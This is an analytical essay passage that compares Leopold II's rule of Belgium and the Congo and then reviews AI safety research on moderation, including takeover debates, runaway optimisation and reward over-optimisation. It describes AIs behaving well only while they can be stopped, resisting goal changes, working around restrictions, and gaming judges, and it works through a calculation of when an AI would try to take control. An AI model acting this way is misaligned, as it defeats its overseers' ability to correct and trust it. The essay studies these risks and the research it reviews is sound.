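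Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. A large programme of road and railway building followed in 1886, and in 1889 a law barred children under twelve from employment. Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, credits Leopold with supporting these reforms and helping to bring in universal male suffrage and compulsory primary schooling, but this gives him too much credit. Parliament extended the vote to all men in 1893 during a general strike, and gave some of them two or three votes each. Schooling became compulsory only in 1914, after Leopold's death. Belgium's record therefore partly reflects changes he couldn't prevent.

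### The rubber system

In the Congo, Leopold answered to no parliament or voters. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) explains how the state drew revenue from the territory. In 1891 it claimed all land it considered vacant, including most of the rubber forests, and it later leased large areas to companies in which it kept a stake. Africans then had to gather rubber from these forests and hand it over as a tax.

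The method of collecting rubber began in the Equator district in 1893 and spread quickly. In the territory of one company, Abir, an agent listed the men in each village and gave each man a quota of four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the village at its expense and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Officials took hostages and sent expeditions against villages that repeatedly missed their quotas, killing the inhabitants and burning houses and crops.

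The Force Publique, which served as the state's army and police, paid its men low wages and large commissions on rubber. It also rewarded them for killing rebels, and they proved each killing by bringing in a severed right hand. Soldiers soon began taking hands from people who had not rebelled, including children.

The state's revenue from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. A decree of 1903 limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but the administration in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising. After a long international campaign against these abuses, Belgium took over the territory in 1908.

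### How many people died

Estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to ten million or more. Nobody had counted the inhabitants in 1885. *Dateline Congo* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita's popular account in The Globalist, gives a population of about 30 million, while the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson estimates 10 to 15 million. The first census, in 1924, found about ten million people. The loss by then would be ten million if half the population had disappeared and 2.5 million if a fifth had.

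The estimate of one half comes largely from the rubber districts, which may not have been typical, although Roes is certain that the crisis extended well beyond them. Reports from the time are also hard to use because, as Sanderson (2000) found in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, fears of depopulation ran through Belgian colonial writing on the subject. In 2020 he modelled several scenarios and concluded that the population could plausibly have fallen by one to five million, most likely near the lower end.

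Historians also disagree about which deaths to attribute to the regime. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed so many people that some historians assign only a small part of the population decline to state violence. Roes replies that forced labour made people more vulnerable to disease and famine, because it exhausted them, displaced them and kept them from their farms. The decline also includes children who were never born. The Globalist therefore treats an upper estimate of the whole decline as a count of killings when it says that the Force Publique may have murdered ten million people.

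*The Crime of the Congo* (2023), a chapter on whether these events were genocide, concludes that the system tended relentlessly towards murder, whether or not anyone intended the slaughter. The comparison with Belgium doesn't depend on whether the events were genocide or on the exact death toll, which was catastrophic by even the lowest estimates.

### The price of support

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with a theory he developed with three colleagues. It assumes that every leader wants first to stay in power and then to control as much money as possible. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

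Suppose a ruler has 100 million francs a year and must give each essential supporter benefits worth 1,000 francs. He can pay them in cash, or he can spend 50 million on railways worth 1,000 francs to every inhabitant. If he needs 100 supporters, cash costs him 100,000 francs and he keeps nearly everything. If he needs 70,000, cash would cost 70 million, so he would build the railways even if he cared about nobody, and the rest of the country could use them too.

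A small coalition is also cheap to keep loyal because its members have a lot to lose. Suppose a rival offers to divide 1 million francs among 100 supporters, but will choose them from 10,000 eligible people. A member of the present coalition has a 1 percent chance of a place in the new one, so the offer is worth 100 francs to her. The ruler can keep all 100 members loyal for little more than 10,000 francs. If only 200 people were eligible, the offer would be worth 5,000 francs to each member, and their loyalty would cost half a million. In this simplified version, the ruler must spend a share of the budget equal to the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

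Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo illustrates the missing-options account in its strongest form. He had the same character and upbringing in both countries and ruled them in the same years, but in the Congo he could do almost anything. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the real Leopold was the one in the Congo, because there he chose the institutions as well as the policies.

The theory fits Belgium better than it fits the Congo. Leopold owned the Congo, so his officials there could hardly have replaced him with a rival, and foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament finally made him give it up. He seems to have had almost nobody to pay off, rather than a small coalition. Other political scientists have found that, across many countries, the sizes of the two groups often fail to predict what leaders do. These objections don't rule out the simpler idea that rulers treat people better when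 they need their support.

### What else differed

Leopold may also have treated the two countries differently because he cared about Belgians and not about the Congolese. He called himself the Free State's "proprietor" and, according to The New York Review of Books, never went there because he feared tropical diseases. Roes describes an imperial elite that considered it natural to dominate "inferior" races. If so, Leopold's objective omitted Congolese lives, and he might have ruled Belgium decently even without a constitution. He voluntarily spent some of his Congo money on grand architecture in Belgium.

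Bueno de Mesquita answers with the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo (called Zaire for most of his rule) from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, yet he stole billions of dollars and, by Bueno de Mesquita's account, murdered hundreds of thousands of people. His example shows that such a regime can exist without racism, though racism may still have made a difference to Leopold's.

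To separate the two explanations, we would want to see Leopold with absolute power over Belgians, or a constrained government ruling the Congolese. The second happened in 1908, when a parliament elected only by Belgians took control of the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita considers this a significant improvement. Roes is more doubtful, because although the worst physical abuses gradually declined, forced rubber collection continued in some areas, and there is little evidence that the takeover was a turning point in practice. France, a republic where all men could vote, also relied on concession companies in the neighbouring French Congo. Elections seem to protect voters, and to protect other people only if the voters care about them.

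Limits and omitted terms therefore explain more together than either does alone. Leopold's indifference to the Congolese would have done them little harm if he had ruled only Belgium, but it became lethal when he gained power over them.

Another explanation is that Leopold needed money and rubber suddenly became valuable. The timing partly supports this. His legal power was unlimited from 1885, but the rubber terror began only in the 1890s, when world demand surged and the Free State was running deficits. Rubber had terrible effects in the Amazon too, as Roger Casement, the British consul who exposed conditions in the Congo, later reported. But debt explains the start of the system better than its continuation. The state's finances improved markedly after 1895, yet Leopold kept pressing for more rubber while he set large sums aside for his imperial projects.

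Roes thinks historians have focused too much on Leopold's character. The Congo state had too little money and too few staff to supervise its agents, who often improvised and copied the methods of slave traders in the east. Leopold had unlimited authority but weak control over how his agents used it, and some of the violence came from that weak control. This doesn't excuse him, since he set the incentives.

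Selection also limits what this case can teach us. Leopold inherited Belgium, but he went looking for a colony and failed several times before he got the Congo. Comparing his rule in the two places doesn't show how a typical person would have ruled the Congo. Nobody assigns absolute power at random, the way lotteries assign money.

Some rulers with few limits on their power have done much better. Bueno de Mesquita mentions Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats with some civic spirit. A ruler who only has to pay a small coalition has money left over, and can spend it on good works as well as on palaces. But good intentions aren't enough. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao Zedong wanted to help the poor, yet Mao's policies inflicted enormous hardship on them.

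### The genie and the secure ruler

The missing-options account doesn't imply that extreme choices have bad results. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a genie offered to people without grand ambitions. Someone who accepted its offer to wipe out malaria would be acting immoderately, because this would be one of the largest changes anyone has ever made. It would also save roughly 600,000 lives a year, and most of us would be grateful.

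A ruler with the genie also has no distant agents who could misuse their orders. Because the genie lists a wish's side effects, a well-meaning ruler needn't cause a famine by mistake. But it lists them in order of how much the wisher would care about them, so it can correct his ignorance without making him care about anything new. If Leopold had wished for rubber, Congolese deaths might have come near the bottom of the list.

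In 2025 and 2026, people debated whether an ordinary person would use such power well, because AI might let one person or a small group take control of the world and keep it. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that we should consider the kind of person who would seize power, not a random person. People vary greatly in kindness, and those willing to take over are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But bad people often mistreat others for gain. A ruler who already had secure power and great wealth would have less reason to do so, and might behave better than while gaining power. On balance, Davidson leaned towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

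Optimists took the point about security much further in 2026. They argue that power corrupted past rulers because it was never safe. A king who might lose his throne and his life had to fear his rivals, reward his allies and squeeze his subjects, and his courtiers lied to him. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would have none of these troubles. Most people wish others more good than ill, the argument goes, so a secure ruler would probably become kinder over the decades. Some optimists put the chance of a good outcome at 90 percent or more, while admitting that they have very little evidence to go on. (They also think it would be safer not to build such an AI yet.)

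A simple calculation shows why they expect so much from slight goodwill. Suppose a ruler divides resources between private projects, *x*, and everybody else, *y*, and maximizes

ln *x* + 0.001 ln *y*.

Everybody else together gets about a tenth of one percent. If the ruler controls a million times as much as today's world economy, that share is about a thousand times today's economy. But this result requires the projects to have diminishing returns, since otherwise the ruler would spend all further growth on them. It also requires that the ruler has some goodwill and that the projects don't need the places where people live.

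Pessimists point to Leopold, who treated people worst where his advantage over them was greatest. Optimists reply that he needed Congolese labour, and a ruler with enough machines would not. That is a fair reply, but people are not much safer when a ruler doesn't need their labour. The early United States had little use for the labour of Native Americans, and took their land. Bueno de Mesquita's theory suggests a similar worry, since a ruler who needs no supporters has no reason to provide public goods. Pessimists add that a ruler could impose a religion or ideology on everyone, and would probably prefer an AI that flatters to one that argues.

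The optimists seem right that rulers have committed much of history's cruelty for gain or out of fear. Without those motives, rulers would act on their other wishes, and we know little about what those would be after a century without opposition. A person who could have any entertainment on request might never reflect on morality, or might first ask for a personality change that made such reflection less likely.

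### An imagined audience

Without external limits, only something internal could restrain such a ruler. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), proposes that most people have such a restraint. In his model, the brain learns from built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased.

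The reward then spreads to situations where the other person is absent and we only imagine what they would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day. For example, he says that a person saving for a car she will buy in three months is usually also rewarded now, because she feels proud of her plan and imagines her friends admiring it. People similarly take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

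External limits, by contrast, depend on somebody noticing and being able to respond. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly rewards a robot whenever she sees it obeying the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* obeying them, and to cheat when it can get away with it. Approval Reward avoids this because it responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, as though admired friends could read them. If Byrnes is right, many people would stay restrained even if every external limit were removed. In terms of the four accounts, approval is part of what they want, and it can cover options they have never met before, because they can imagine how their friends would react to almost anything.

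The desire for approval can't explain moderation by itself, because its effect depends on whose approval a person wants. Byrnes observes that ordinary people used to find it hard to believe that anyone would take a high-paying job just to give the money away. The practice became more common once there was a community that admired it. Approval can therefore encourage extreme behaviour as well as restrain it. Leopold may have had a normal desire for approval, but from Belgians and other Europeans, many of whom admired empire-builders, rather than from the people his agents were killing. An absolute ruler could also surround himself with admirers, and after enough years he might find it hard to imagine anyone else's opinion.

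The proposal is still speculative. Byrnes hypothesizes that the reward comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and he says nobody has worked out all the details of how it operates in people.

He predicts that an agent without it would care about outcomes in the world and take whatever steps led to them, however strange or shocking to people. It would try to keep its goals from changing, because an agent that wants something to happen next week has a reason to keep wanting it until then. It would use people or work around them, whichever was convenient. It might behave impeccably while others could stop it, as Leopold did in Belgium, so we could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once they couldn't.

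Byrnes expects this of AI systems that learn mainly by pursuing rewards, unless their designers build in something like Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. His argument is weaker if an agent has other reasons to care about people. He describes a separate reward for sympathy, and an agent that directly wanted others to flourish would have a reason to treat them well even if it didn't care about their opinion. But it might help them in ways they hated, because their disapproval would matter to it only as evidence about their welfare.

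## Language models as they become more capable

Byrnes's prediction is about AI systems that learn mainly by pursuing rewards. Language models learn first by predicting human text, and then from rewards that developers give for useful answers. Most of the text comes from people who balance their aims, so the models could have learned moderation from it. They also become more capable every year, so they are the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether human-like moderation lasts.

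### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that steadily pursues a wrong goal should make much the same mistake whenever it faces the same task. To see whether models do this, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave them the same tasks over and over, in most tests at least 30 times each. They split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the percentage of the error that comes from variance.

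Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers B with probability *p* and A otherwise. In one of the paper's versions of the formula, the error is 2*p*, of which 2*p*² is bias² and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so incoherence, which is variance as a share of error, is 1 − *p*. A model that is wrong every time has an incoherence of 0, and one that is wrong three times in 30 has an incoherence of 90 percent. High incoherence therefore means only that a model's mistakes differ from the answers it usually gives, and such a model may still answer consistently most of the time.

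The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about their own conduct, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were.

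Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than usual were considerably more incoherent, though about equally successful. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined.

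Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their mistakes were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were as inconsistent as those of small models or more so, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate test, much smaller networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at moving towards it consistently.

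Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had clear right answers and training objectives that they believe matched what people wanted. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink towards zero.

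The conclusion is too strong even with this condition. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied to the critique and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

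The paper also includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein (2023) first published on a blog. Four people drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey had so few judges that its results are closer to hunches than to a measurement. It may also have counted moderation as incoherence. In Sohl-Dickstein's theory, an agent is less coherent when a single goal describes its behaviour less well. By that standard, the translator, who also cares about her friends and her garden, is less coherent than a thermostat. So the results fit the complete-objective account about as well as they fit the idea that intelligent agents are erratic.

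### Erratic but not moderate

An erratic agent doesn't have to balance its aims. Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, and the value of the result is √*a* + √*b*. A moderate agent chooses five of each and gets 4.47. An erratic agent tosses a coin and puts all ten units into whichever good comes up. Its choices also average five of each, but every one is extreme and worth only 3.16.

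The coin-tosser's errors, measured against the best split, are all variance, so its incoherence is 100 percent. An agent that always puts everything into *a* also gets 3.16, but its incoherence is 0. The measure separates these two immoderate agents, which do equally badly, and doesn't apply to the moderate one, which makes no errors. A small chance of an extreme choice can matter a great deal when the choice is irreversible. An agent that makes such a choice in 1 percent of its runs will almost certainly have made one after 500 runs.

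Incoherence is therefore evidence against a premise of the catastrophe argument, that capable agents pursue one goal steadily, but it doesn't support any of the four accounts of moderation. If randomness does restrain an agent, we should expect the restraint to fade with better error correction, much as the bounded-search account predicts for better search. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group while bias stayed the same. Averaging would turn the coin-tosser into a moderate agent. It would turn an agent that aims at *a* but often slips into a more reliable maximizer of *a*. (They note that averaging is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, since it can't undo its actions and try again.)

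More capable agents may also seem erratic because they attempt more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested agents on tasks of different lengths and counted "meltdowns", in which an agent's sequence of actions becomes unusually unpredictable. The two models with the best scores on very long tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, melted down in 19 and 13 percent of them, and the other models in at most 4 percent. According to the paper, the better models melt down more because they try ambitious strategies with many steps, while weaker ones follow shallow routines and never finish. If so, the weaker models were steady because they were limited in what they could work out, which fits the bounded-search account, and this steadiness disappeared in better models.

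### Keeping two quantities in balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested balance directly by running two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four simple tasks, ten times each for 100 steps. At every step, the model read the current quantities and its latest reward, then answered with one or two numbers.

In the first task, the model harvested food that grew back more slowly when little was left. In the second, it had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target. In the third, it had to keep two drifting quantities near their own targets, and going over a target counted as failure, as did falling short. In the fourth, it divided up to ten units per step between two quantities, where more of either was always better but with diminishing returns.

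Both models mostly succeeded with a single target, though in the food task GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much. With two targets, both models often started well and then let one quantity grow far above its target. In one run, a quantity was already 309 above its target, and GPT-4o mini only had to add nothing and wait. Instead it added 20 units, then 25, then 30. By the end it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 too high.

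The fourth task produced similar failures. The table gives the final totals of three runs. Two of them included a hint that the model should keep the quantities balanced. The hint helped considerably but didn't always work.

| Run | Quantity A | Quantity B | Plain sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with hint | 659 | 571 | 1,230 | 49.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no hint | 1,076 | 154 | 1,230 | 45.2 |
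| GPT-4o mini, with hint | 125 | 1,105 | 1,230 | 44.4 |

I calculated the last two columns, using square roots to represent the task's diminishing returns. The lopsided runs score clearly worse with square roots, but all three runs have the same plain sum. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on a plain sum of several rewards causes the lopsided behavior, because the model never learns that balance matters. If so, greater capability wouldn't fix the problem, since a better maximizer of a plain sum has no more reason to balance its terms.

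They also hypothesize that the models were copying their own past answers, which form a pattern after a few steps. Language models are very good at continuing patterns. I think this fits the runaway case better. A model maximizing its total could have asked for thousands of units at once, but GPT-4o mini went up in fives. In the lopsided run with a hint, it went from 5 units of B to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, then stayed at 10 because that was the limit. The researchers note that the models didn't strictly need their earlier moves, so hiding those moves would be a simple test. If the failures stopped, that would mean the models had lost track of the task, and more capable ones should stay balanced.

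*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives no overall failure rates, and some runs went well to the end. It explains that averages would hide the problem, because a run that favours A and a run that favours B look balanced when combined. That is a good reason to examine single runs, but a count of the failed runs would still have been useful. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a 2025 research plan, proposes a "Runaway Index" to measure such behaviour.

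A February 2026 revision of the BioBlue paper covered only the same two models, both released in 2024. Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would do better. Thomas Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that leading models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes. They attributed the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which the BioBlue models lacked. By November 2026 the evaluation group METR put the task length for public models at up to 27 hours. But finishing a long task with one clear goal doesn't show that a model can balance two goals, so someone still needs to run the BioBlue experiment on current models.

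### Balance under pressure

A model might also balance several aims only until someone tells it not to. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models business decisions in which one option was good all round and another did irreversible harm for a quick gain. They applied six levels of pressure: a neutral request, a mention of performance targets, an instruction to treat one metric as the sole objective, a threat to decommission the model, an instruction to ignore side effects, and maximal pressure.

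An ordinary Qwen3 model chose the irreversible option about 25 percent of the time on average, and 64 to 77 percent of the time in the "tail" scenarios, which test stewardship under pressure. Northen and Wang then trained three versions of the model on a small collection of texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together. These versions chose the irreversible option 0.4 to 8.6 percent of the time on average. The most heavily trained version was the least robust of the three, so more training of this kind doesn't reliably strengthen the disposition to avoid irreversible choices.

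They also told the models to talk warmly about sustainability while basing their decisions on the near-term business figure. The ordinary model's average rose from 25 to 97 percent, but the most robust trained version's average rose only from 0.4 to 6.8 percent.

On the complete-objective account, an agent told to pursue one aim should still give its other aims their usual weight. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't rob a bank to meet an employer's revenue target. How the ordinary model balanced its aims depended heavily on its instructions, while the trained versions behaved more as if the other aims were their own. In a survey of 21 models, the best ones almost never chose the irreversible option. Northen and Wang warn that at this level their test can't distinguish a deep disposition from a shallow one that nobody has yet found a way to break.

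Having few options can also restrain a model. Seungpil Lee and colleagues had language models play simulated slot machines, and bankruptcies rose substantially when the models could set their own targets and choose how much to bet. This supports the missing-options account, since fixed bets had kept the models' losses down. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions in tests and internal use, they had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Such restrictions work only until a model finds a way around them, so they should become less reliable as models get better at searching for workarounds.

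### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Developers can't judge every answer by hand, so they often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The simplest way to use one is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising *n* improves the search without changing either model, so it can be used to test the effect of this one kind of capability gain separately from others.

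Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in a thousand, which is worthless but gets a score of 10.

| Answers compared (*n*) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |

At first, the best answer improves as the number of answers grows. Beyond about 30 answers, the growing chance of including a worthless one outweighs this improvement. The score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at scores would not know that quality had peaked.

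The experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Neth mentions, first released in 2022, found the same rise and fall. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to copy it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. True quality, as the large model judged it, roughly followed

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants and *d* measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Because *d* grows slowly, from about 1.2 for ten answers to 2.4 for a thousand and 3.6 for a million, the decline can take a great deal of selection to appear. Larger reward models and more training data made it less severe.

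The problem persisted in 2026, when developers were using AI judges to improve AI agents automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that a judge scored highest. One of the agent's jobs was to flag missing tax clauses. A wrong label in the data made a correct flag look like a false alarm, so the program deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse. In another case, a fault in how the system read the judge's output led it to choose instructions stripped of essential content over every legitimate alternative.

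These were ordinary bugs, much like the vinegar in Dantzig's data, and not subtle flaws in a learned reward. But they show that even a simple bug in a judge can mislead a search. The search relies on the judge at every step, so it keeps moving in the wrong direction, whereas using the judge once would produce only one wrong number.

Over-optimization makes the bounded-search account more worrying. In the table, a developer who stops at 30 answers gets better results than one who compares a thousand, even without knowing that the reward model has a flaw. The limit on search compensates for an error in the objective. The example also illustrates why the objective has to cover new options on the complete-objective account.

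### Designing for enough

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a method, inspired by human satisficing, that steers a model's answers as the model produces them, without retraining. The developer picks one goal to maximize, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum standard for others, such as harmlessness. On one set of test questions, the method beat the best competing method for combining goals by 22.3 percent on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, while meeting the standard for harmlessness.

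Simon's job seeker sets a standard for every aim and stops when a job meets them all. Maximizing one goal while holding the others to a standard follows only half of this method, because it still pushes one goal as far as possible. Suppose that helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, are limited by *h*² + *s*² ≤ 100, and that an agent maximizes *h* while keeping *s* at 6 or above. The best choice is *s* = 6 and *h* = 8, which looks balanced. If a more capable system raises the limit to 400, *h* rises to about 19 and *s* stays at 6. An agent that maximized *h* + *s* would have raised both from about 7 to about 14.

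Minimum standards keep the secondary goals from collapsing but don't ensure that they improve as systems become more capable. The developer would have to keep raising the standards, just as Simon thought people raise their aspiration levels. The standards also protect only the goals the developer remembers to list, and only as well as somebody can measure them.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts with what an AI wants instead of how it searches. Training may give an AI preferences that nobody intended, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Some of these would take almost no resources to satisfy. Redwood Research compares them to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

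The proposal is for developers to find out what the AI wants and provide it, as long as nobody catches the AI undermining them. To set the amount, they offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, such as a 99 percent chance of the inexpensive thing it wants most and otherwise a neutral outcome. They choose the guaranteed reward that makes the AI roughly indifferent between the two. During normal use, the AI gets this reward for cooperating, plus a small bonus for good work.

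An AI with only such wants would have little reason to rebel. If it is 95 percent sure that the developers will keep their promise, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent of the most it could hope for. It would try to take control only if it put its chance of success above 94 percent. Without the deal, it might expect cooperation to get it only a fifth of what it wants, and it would then try to take control even if it put its chance of success at 21 percent.

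The proposal relies on satiable preferences, so it belongs with the complete-objective account and has the same weakness. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones drive nearly all of its remaining choices, as the slowest-saturating term does when a budget grows. The AI would still be more wary of getting caught than one with only ambitious motives, because it could lose its reward. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, though developers could test for that.

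It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused both options. An AI might deny having preferences because it has none, because it doesn't believe the offer, or because it expects developers to disapprove of what it wants.

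Redwood Research says that giving AIs what they want when it is easy to provide won't work indefinitely, and the calculation above shows why. The AI's reward for cooperating can't rise much above 94 percent of what it wants, but its chance of successfully taking control can keep rising as it becomes more capable. Once that chance passes 94 percent, an AI with no other reason to leave people in charge does better by taking over, even if all it wants is a high score.
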